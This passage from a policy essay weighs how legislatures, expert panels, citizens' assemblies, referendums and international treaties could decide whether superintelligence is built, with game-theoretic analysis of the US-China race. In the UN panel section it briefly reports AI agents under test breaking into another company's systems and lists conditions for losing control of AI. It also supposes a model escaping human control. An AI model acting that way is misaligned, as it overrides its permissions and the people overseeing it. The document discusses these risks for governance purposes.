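| Question | What experts would report first | Who would settle it | What experts would do afterward |
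|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | The likely benefits and dangers, and whether less capable AI could provide most of the benefits | The legislature, perhaps after a citizens' assembly or a referendum | Nothing, unless the answer is yes |
| How much risk to accept | What each possible limit would mean, and which limits any test could check | The legislature | Apply the limit |
| Whether a system meets the standard | Which tests exist and how often they miss a dangerous model | The expert panel | Judge each model and publish the reasons |
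| When to proceed | What another year of research might achieve, and what the delay would cost | The legislature, by setting conditions | Check whether developers have met them |

The first report should give legislators each panel member's estimate of the danger, with the member's reasons, rather than a single number. The nine-member panel described earlier gave estimates from 0.1 to 90 percent, which averaged 5.8 percent by one method and 19.8 percent by another. Legislators who saw only the first figure would be relying on a choice of method without knowing it.

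*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. Citizens would say what society values and how much risk it will bear, while specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which takes speed, training and sometimes access to dangerous information. Xiyue usefully adds that citizens could set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials had stayed within them. For example, citizens might agree that the regulator could shut down Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, for 30 days on suspicion alone but would need published evidence to extend the shutdown.

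In the British vote, Parliament approved two specific techniques for preventing one kind of disease, and everyone could read what they were, but a vote for "safe superintelligence" would approve something that nobody can yet describe. A legislature could instead authorize development only up to a stated level of ability and require another vote to go beyond it. This would also address the problem of a panel approving superintelligence one license at a time.

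### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to match the wider population on traits such as age, sex and region. They hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and make recommendations. The lottery makes an assembly hard to fill with allies, unlike the Cambridge board, whose members were picked by an official.

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies most successfully. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 percent of those voting favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. The government put the ban to a referendum in 2018, and 66.4 percent voted to remove it. A later assembly led to two proposed amendments, on the family and on care, but the government changed the assembly's wording, and in March 2024 voters rejected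 the amendments by 68 and 74 percent.

In France, 150 citizens produced 149 climate proposals in 2020 after President Macron promised to pass them on "without filter". He rejected three almost immediately, and the government weakened or delayed many others. In 2021, the citizens gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

Governments usually do better than that, at least in what they agree to. In 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had data on how public authorities responded to 55 assemblies and similar exercises. The authorities had accepted more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the cases and none in about a tenth. Many of the cases dealt with local questions such as planning, in which no industry had billions of dollars at stake, so the figures probably overstate how often a government would follow an assembly on AI.

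The commitments a government makes before consulting the public seem to matter. Two analyses in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, which cover online participation in the United States under President Obama and in Singapore, warn that people may take part in large numbers without influencing anything unless institutions commit to using the results. A statute could require the legislature to vote within 60 days on an AI assembly's recommendations as the assembly worded them. Legislators could still vote no, but they would have to do so publicly.

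Another criticism, made in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, is that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after a few months, while parties, unions, churches and campaign groups could still object if a president later tried to dismiss the panel. This is a good reason not to rely on assemblies alone, though most of those organizations have yet to form a position on superintelligence.

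### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, propose a global assembly. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but will give up if they expect others to. They argue that companies and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, but each must believe that its rivals will keep to the slowdown. That takes verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply thresholds the companies wrote cannot be that witness for a rival government. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the frontier companies and national governments.

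*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for choosing citizens by lottery. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate shows, on a small scale, how this could work worldwide. A computer picked 100 places, favoring those where more people live. Local organizations recruited several candidates in each place, and a lottery chose one of them. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent successor, also starting with climate, and argues for using such an assembly on AI. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance.

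If the 100 members of a global assembly matched the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. That is fair to the people who would bear the risk, but the American government could easily dismiss a verdict when Americans had cast only 4 percent of the votes. The assembly's independence would also be hard to guarantee. Members from an authoritarian country might fear their government's reaction, and whoever pays for interpreters and other expenses could try to influence the outcome.

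The members also couldn't check on their own whether a company had kept to an agreed pace. They would need inspectors, and would have to decide which ones to believe. They would be better placed to say what pace people could accept, since most of them would have no stake in who wins. The 2021 assembly had no formal power over any government. An AI assembly could gain some if several governments promised in advance to answer its recommendations or to act on them together.

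The Effective Altruism Forum post *World Citizen Assembly about AI Announcement* illustrates the problem of timing with an imagined world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. If that assembly had treated air pollution as important and climate change as a long-term matter, people might have cited its verdict for decades. The post also predicts that AI safety won't come up in most countries' assemblies unless organizers put it on the agenda. Organizers should therefore give an assembly on superintelligence a specific question and reconvene it at fixed intervals, or whenever experts report a major change.

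### Deliberation with the help of AI

Software can let many more people take part. In 2024, the Taiwanese government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers to ask what to do about scam advertisements that used AI to impersonate famous people. Thousands volunteered, and a lottery chose a representative group of 447. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system in each virtual room displayed transcripts, summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds.

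Another AI model combined the groups' proposals, and 85 percent of participants agreed with the result. The main measures were to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms pay for losses from deepfakes that users hadn't asked to see, and slow down services that didn't comply. The legislature passed a law with support from several parties. Tang reports that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. Enforcement presumably caused most of that fall, and legislators might have passed a law without the assembly, but the assembly gave them a package that they knew ordinary people could accept. Tang, then the minister, also helped by admitting at the start to not knowing what a proportionate response would be.

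The exercise's one rule was that each table had to find something everyone there could live with, and only those proposals went further. This rule suits a question about how to regulate advertisements, where people can adjust the details until nobody objects strongly, much better than it suits a yes-or-no question. If 10 percent of the population could not live with a proposal, a table of ten would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no such person, so the proposal would survive at about 15 of the 44 tables. If 30 percent could not live with it, the chance would fall to 3 percent, and it would survive at about one table. Both a ban on superintelligence and a decision to build it would probably be eliminated. An AI assembly could use the rule to draft the options but would then need an ordinary vote to choose between them.

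In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes a three-tier process on a far larger scale, arguing that a traditional worldwide assembly could take too long. In the first tier, AI models would, within months, interview hundreds of millions of people about what they want AI to do and never do, and draft a global constitution from the answers. In the second, people from many countries would test that draft in live online discussions. Later, in the third, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would contribute to a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cannot ignore without some harm to their reputation.

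The first tier would depend on the companies that the public is supposed to judge, because only ChatGPT, Gemini and a few other services reach so many people. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She hopes that using several models to check each other would work better than relying on one, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control them all.

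Even perfect summaries would not make the sample representative. Suppose that half the world uses chatbots, and that 60 percent of users but only 30 percent of everyone else want superintelligence. Then 45 percent of all people want it. A consultation of 100 million users would put the figure at 60 percent, with almost no random error, while a random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within three points of the truth. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. That is a reasonable reply for a document that people can amend, but it would not help if a company cited the unamended draft as permission to build something irreversible.

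Companies can also consult the public without committing to follow what it says. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. The model was less biased than the standard version in some areas. Yet, as Landemore points out, a small internal team with some outside experts wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

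Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets standards for any AI summary of public opinion. The summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, let readers trace each claim to the original comments and let participants challenge it. Officials should also show how the summary affected a decision. A public body could meet most of these standards by publishing the comments without names and giving the same set to several independent teams. If one team's summary left out everyone who wanted a ban, comparing it with the others would reveal the omission.

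### Referendums

Tang acknowledges that lotteries leave nearly everyone out, and suggests that organizers combine them with local meetings and more direct democracy. Referendums are open to every voter, and countries have held them on dangerous technologies.

The closest parallel to a public vote on switching on a superintelligence is Austria's referendum of November 1978. The country had finished its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, and the government asked voters whether to start it. They rejected it by 50.5 percent to 49.5, or about 30,000 votes, and the plant has never run. The vote shows that a democracy can decide not to use a machine it has already paid for. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

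In 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters approved a less drastic measure, a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has extended it several times. A moratorium with an end date seems better suited to AI than a permanent decision, because it requires someone to review the evidence again.

The United States has never held a national referendum, and its Constitution doesn't provide for one. California and many other states let voters pass laws directly, so voters there could decide on limits like those in SB 27, though Congress could override the result. Federal legislators could instead announce that they would vote on superintelligence only after the next election, so voters could question every candidate about it.

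### What the polls found in 2025 and 2026

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls on the speed of AI.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
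| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
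| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

In the four polls with results broken down by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but in three of them most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

In the two polls that asked what companies should do, 55 percent of people wanted them to stop or slow down in one, and 77 percent did in the other, a week later. The margin of error on the difference is only about 4 points, so random error can't explain the 22-point gap. The pollsters draw their samples differently, but the wording probably explains most of the gap. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to stop and implied that the pause would end, and two and a half times as many people chose to stop as in the other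 poll.

A *Wall Street Journal* poll that Austin cites found that 63 percent favored pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. Someone who just didn't want a data center next door might have said yes.

None of these questions mentioned superintelligence, but two polls from 2025 asked about AI smarter than humans, both for groups that want to restrict it. In January, a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI found that 60 percent favored banning the development of "smarter-than-human" models. In the autumn, a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, found that 64 percent thought such AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. Combining "wait for proof" with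 "never" gives a large majority against building it now, but doesn't show how many would support building it after such proof.

In the British poll, only 9 percent trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. A Gallup survey of more than 3,000 Americans in spring 2025 found that 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, while just under half wanted the government to do it. According to Austin, 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. These answers support letting experts judge individual systems, but the pollsters didn't ask about letting experts decide whether to build superintelligence.

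### Ignorance, changes of mind and money

Polls give only broad indicators of how people might judge a proposal, as *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, observes (Frazier, 2026). Many respondents have never thought about superintelligence, and some may picture a better search engine. That is a strong objection to letting a poll settle how to test Larch. It is a weaker objection to letting one settle how much danger to accept, since voters don't need to understand neural networks to decide whether they would take a 5 percent risk of dying for a chance at longer lives. They do need to know that experts disagree about whether the risk is 5 percent. The surveys of AI researchers showed that many experts hadn't thought much about the question either.

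Assemblies can supply this knowledge, but members who learn a lot may end up with views far from the public's. In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen residents to review its electoral system. They recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent of voters agreed, short of the 60 percent the government required. An assembly's verdict is good evidence of what the public would think after hearing the arguments, but it doesn't amount to the public's consent.

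British Columbia also shows how quickly opinion can shift. When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, support had fallen to 39 percent. Opinion on AI could move as far in either direction if AI helped cure a disease or caused a disaster. Some of this movement is sensible, because people should change their minds when they learn something. But a single vote may be held when opinion is unusually favorable or hostile, and an irreversible decision shouldn't depend on that timing.

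Money is probably the most serious threat to a referendum on AI. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Their opponents spent roughly a tenth of that, and the companies won with 59 percent of the vote. AI companies have far more at stake, and they can reach many voters directly through their chatbots. A company can't campaign to win over a citizens' assembly before the lottery, because nobody knows who the members will be, but it can still try to influence which experts address them and what they read. To limit this, each side could choose half of the witnesses, as in the Cambridge mock trial, and the members could call others. Many countries could limit spending on a referendum by law, but American courts have treated such limits on ballot measures as violations of free speech.

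### What would count as strong public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before a ban is lifted but doesn't define it. To answer the three objections, a workable definition would have to require a vote on a question that names superintelligence and gives the experts' highest and lowest estimates. Before the vote, an assembly would hear both sides and publish its reasons. At least 60 percent of voters would have to say yes, including most supporters of each major party, and they would have to say yes again about a year later. Tucker's test of settled preferences similarly requires support that lasts and crosses party lines.

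Using a chatbot wouldn't count as consent to building superintelligence, and neither would failing to protest. A poll could show that public buy-in was missing, though it couldn't prove that buy-in existed. The 2025 and 2026 polls show fairly convincingly that it is missing. The size of the majority that wants more caution varies with the wording of the question, but no wording has produced a majority for going faster.

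The threshold lets 41 percent of voters delay something that 59 percent want, and if superintelligence would cure diseases, some people would die because of the delay. The best defense of the threshold is that supporters can try again after losing a vote, but nobody could undo a disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny will find that unconvincing, and might prefer a simple majority and a shorter gap between the votes. The legislature should set the threshold and the gap before a particular system is ready, when nobody yet knows which rule would favor it.

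## Deciding across borders

If an American panel approved Larch, the hypothetical AI model from earlier sections, and Larch escaped human control, people in Nigeria or Brazil would suffer as much as anyone. They would have had no way to elect or dismiss anyone who took part in the decision.

Refusing Larch creates a different problem, because a refusal binds only companies that the United States can regulate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

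Suppose Larch's successor is a superintelligence with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival country might build a more careless one, with a 10 percent risk, if the United States held back. If the rival is certain to do so, refusing approval raises the risk from 5 to 10 percent. If there is only a 30 percent chance that it will, refusing lowers the risk from 5 to 3 percent. But both comparisons hold only if an American superintelligence would stop the rival from building its own. If the rival would go ahead anyway, approval adds the risk from the American system to the risk from the rival's.

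### The race as two different games

The usual argument for racing is that two countries might both prefer to wait, but waiting alone would be too risky for either. Whether this is right depends on how dangerous the race is.

Suppose the United States and China can each wait or race. If one wins safely, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both wait, each gets 6, and a catastrophe gives each of them −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely.

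We first assume a risk of 1 percent if one country races and 2 percent if both do. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Each cell below gives the American payoff first.

| Risk of 1% or 2% | China waits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US waits** | 6, 6 | −1, 8.9 |
| **US races** | 8.9, −1 | 2.9, 2.9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2.9, although each would have gotten 6 if neither had raced.

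Now raise the risk to 5 percent if one country races and 8 percent if both do.

| Risk of 5% or 8% | China waits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US waits** | 6, 6 | −5, 4.5 |
| **US races** | 4.5, −5 | −3.4, −3.4 |

This is a stag hunt, the game Landemore and Tang compared the AI race to. Each country does best by waiting if the other waits and by racing if the other races. The United States should wait if it thinks there is more than about a 52 percent chance that China is waiting.

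At still higher risks, there is no reason to race. If the risk is 10 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, a country whose rival is racing gets −10 by waiting and −16 by joining. Scher and colleagues seem to have this case in mind when they call the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk from a single racer passes 3.6 percent. The two countries could disagree about which game they are playing just because their experts disagree about the danger. The threshold also rises with the value of winning. A government that expected victory to bring lasting dominance might value it at 50 instead of 10, and would then prefer racing alone to waiting together until the risk passed 29 percent.

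Inspections can help in both games. In the stag hunt, they give each country a reason to believe that the other is waiting. In the prisoner's dilemma, they have to catch a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing too, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 8.9 to 2.9. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance of early detection is above about 48 percent.

### What the talks reveal

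The best evidence would be what each government would do if it were certain the other had stopped. Nobody can observe that directly, but a government that opened its own data centers to inspectors before getting anything in return would probably be playing a stag hunt, since it would give up the chance to cheat. Internal estimates of the danger would also help if they leaked or the governments exchanged them.

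Neither country has gone that far. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). There had been no official contact on the subject for two years. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session took place in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

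President Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House claimed that both would now call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese list of results still used the term "AI" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

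When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how that would work. Because the pledge concerns how armies use AI, a company in either country could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

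Other actions look more like a prisoner's dilemma. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both, and adds that the two presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

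A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Thorbecke (2026) quotes this warning in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* and argues that the talks should aim only to show each side what the other fears and what it is doing about it. That is a sensible first step, because it could correct a mistaken belief that the other side would never wait. But Beijing might hesitate, since the former American officials quoted in Chow's article favor the talks partly for what they would reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

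The evidence so far fits two governments that take the danger seriously enough to talk about it but not enough to give anything up. That could change. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. She also suggested in her September column that American companies feel the most pressure from one another. If so, a national law that slowed all of them equally would remove much of that pressure without a treaty, at least until the Chinese companies caught up.

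### A UN panel that reports

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. No state has a veto, so when the United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, they still went ahead.

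The panel's job is to assess evidence for governments. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it issued its first single-topic brief, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel's release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies three conditions for losing control of AI, all present in this incident: a goal that people didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated uncertainty as evidence that people would keep control.

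The panel can't inspect a company, set a limit or stop a model, but it could affect the race by giving both governments an estimate of the danger that neither had written. In the example above, a shared finding that the risk was 5 percent instead of 1 percent would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. That would work only if both governments trusted the panel, which is difficult to achieve. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries explains that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments won't use findings that don't take political realities into account.

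### A treaty run by the United States and China

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop the race by law. It would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the treaty's limit, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models but train them only a little further. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

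The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

To make the limits checkable, countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to a declared site. The rule would cover any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Chips are easier to track while a few companies make nearly all of them. American export controls may therefore be making a future treaty harder to verify by pushing China to make its own chips.

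A technical body would employ the experts. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the body's head, and each council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

This veto keeps either country from loosening the limits alone, but it also lets either one block tightening them. The limits would need tightening if algorithms kept improving. At the recent rate, a training run at the limit in two years would match one nine times as large today. The research ban should slow this improvement but probably wouldn't stop it.

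The veto does more damage to surprise inspections, which need the agreement of the whole council. China or the United States could therefore block the inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. On a council of two, that rule would prevent the accused country from blocking an inspection by itself.

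The draft also allows members to sabotage an illegal project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. This might deter a small country, but an attack on the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of restarting the race.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also wanted it in place before anyone trained a model that could do much of AI research by itself, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as which new ones they train. Amodei's account of AI building its successors suggests that such a model is close, if it doesn't already exist.

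The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest it might end once researchers had spent years successfully making AI systems do what people intend, and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. But the two governments on the council could amend the treaty without any other member's consent, so they would decide for everyone when to build a superintelligence.

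### A project led by democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together and then go on to build superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that once ran the world's communications satellites.

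The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. China could join later. Countries that stayed out and agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits and access to some of the project's AI. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that refused.

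The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision alone, while it would take four of the other founders together to block one.

That check on American power is weaker than it looks. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but couldn't vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes (67.5 percent), just over two-thirds. The rule about founders would then be the only restraint, and the draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal omits that rule. Forethought does, however, propose physical restraints. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data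 centers, and nobody could decrypt the finished model without two-thirds of the founders.

Experts would have a surprisingly small role in the project. A committee might decide whether the project had reached AGI, but Forethought doesn't specify who would appoint it. Governments would choose the developer, agree on a safety policy and decide when to release a model.

A single project could remove the pressure its members put on each other, and a large lead would give it time to pause. But Forethought's proposal would fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which Forethought admits would speed up development. To Beijing, the project would look very much like an American-led race, and Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

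### Two nuclear precedents

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a US plan to put nuclear technology under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would recruit its staff for their competence. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

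The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It was also building a bomb of its own and didn't want foreign inspectors. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council.

Baruch had a good reason to remove the veto, since a violator could use it to suspend the rules. But Soviet leaders expected the other members to outvote them, so removing it also gave them a reason to refuse. The MIRI draft gives both rivals a veto, which makes it easier to sign but harder to enforce. It does avoid Baruch's problem with timing, because both countries would stop at the same time.

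The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, attempts much less. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and report what they find. A board of 35 countries then decides by majority vote whether a country has broken its commitments, and can refer the case to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Scher and colleagues say they modeled their executive council on this board, but the board is much larger and has no vetoes.

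States have sometimes ignored the inspectors' findings. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, and the United States invaded about two weeks later. The board referred North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium records, but this correct warning didn't stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006. Governments had 13 years to respond, whereas a secret AI project might need only months to succeed.

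| Body | Who appoints the experts? | Does any state have a veto? | What can the experts do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | No | Report |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China appoint the head of the technical body | Yes, each council member | Approve or pause training, and change limits for 30 days |
| Forethought's project | Not specified | The US, on major decisions | Perhaps judge whether AGI has arrived |
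| Baruch Plan | The new authority would have recruited its own staff | Not over punishment | Own or manage dangerous activities |
| IAEA | The board appoints the agency's head, with the approval of all members | Not on the board, but five have one in the Security Council | Inspect and report |

### Would a few powers hold everyone else back?

Powerful countries have used safety to restrict weaker ones before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade other members to acquire any. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament. They still have thousands of warheads, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. A country that wanted to train its own large model for its schools and hospitals could make the same complaint about the MIRI draft,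 because it would have to join to get the chips and would have no vote as a member.

Forethought calls the founding group it proposes "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. The nine founders have about 9 percent of the world's population and would start with 67 percent of the votes. Forethought reserves 10 percent of the shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with 18 percent of the world's population, would get slightly less than 1 percent of the shares.

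The MIRI draft is a better answer because its ban would also stop the United States and China, which have the most to lose from it. That makes it fairer than the nuclear treaty, though those two countries could still agree to exempt their own projects. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Most countries already have no say in whether it is built, so the treaty would take little influence from them.

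A few powerful governments, like an expert panel, have a stronger claim to block superintelligence on everyone's behalf than to build it. Their claim to block doesn't extend to ordinary medical or teaching models, so a majority of all the treaty's members, rather than two governments, could decide which of those models to exempt.

Adding countries to the council would make it more representative, but not if each new member got a veto. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of supporting a necessary tightening of the limits, two members would both agree 64 percent of the time, and five would all agree only 33 percent of the time. A larger council could let the technical body's changes stand unless a majority objected. Lifting the ban should be harder, perhaps requiring three-quarters of all members, including most countries in each region, after a global citizens' assembly had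 given its view. A minority of countries could then delay a superintelligence that most of the world wanted. Governments that could not accept the delay would have to persuade the others that the superintelligence was safe, and offer them a large enough share of the benefits to make the remaining risk worth taking.
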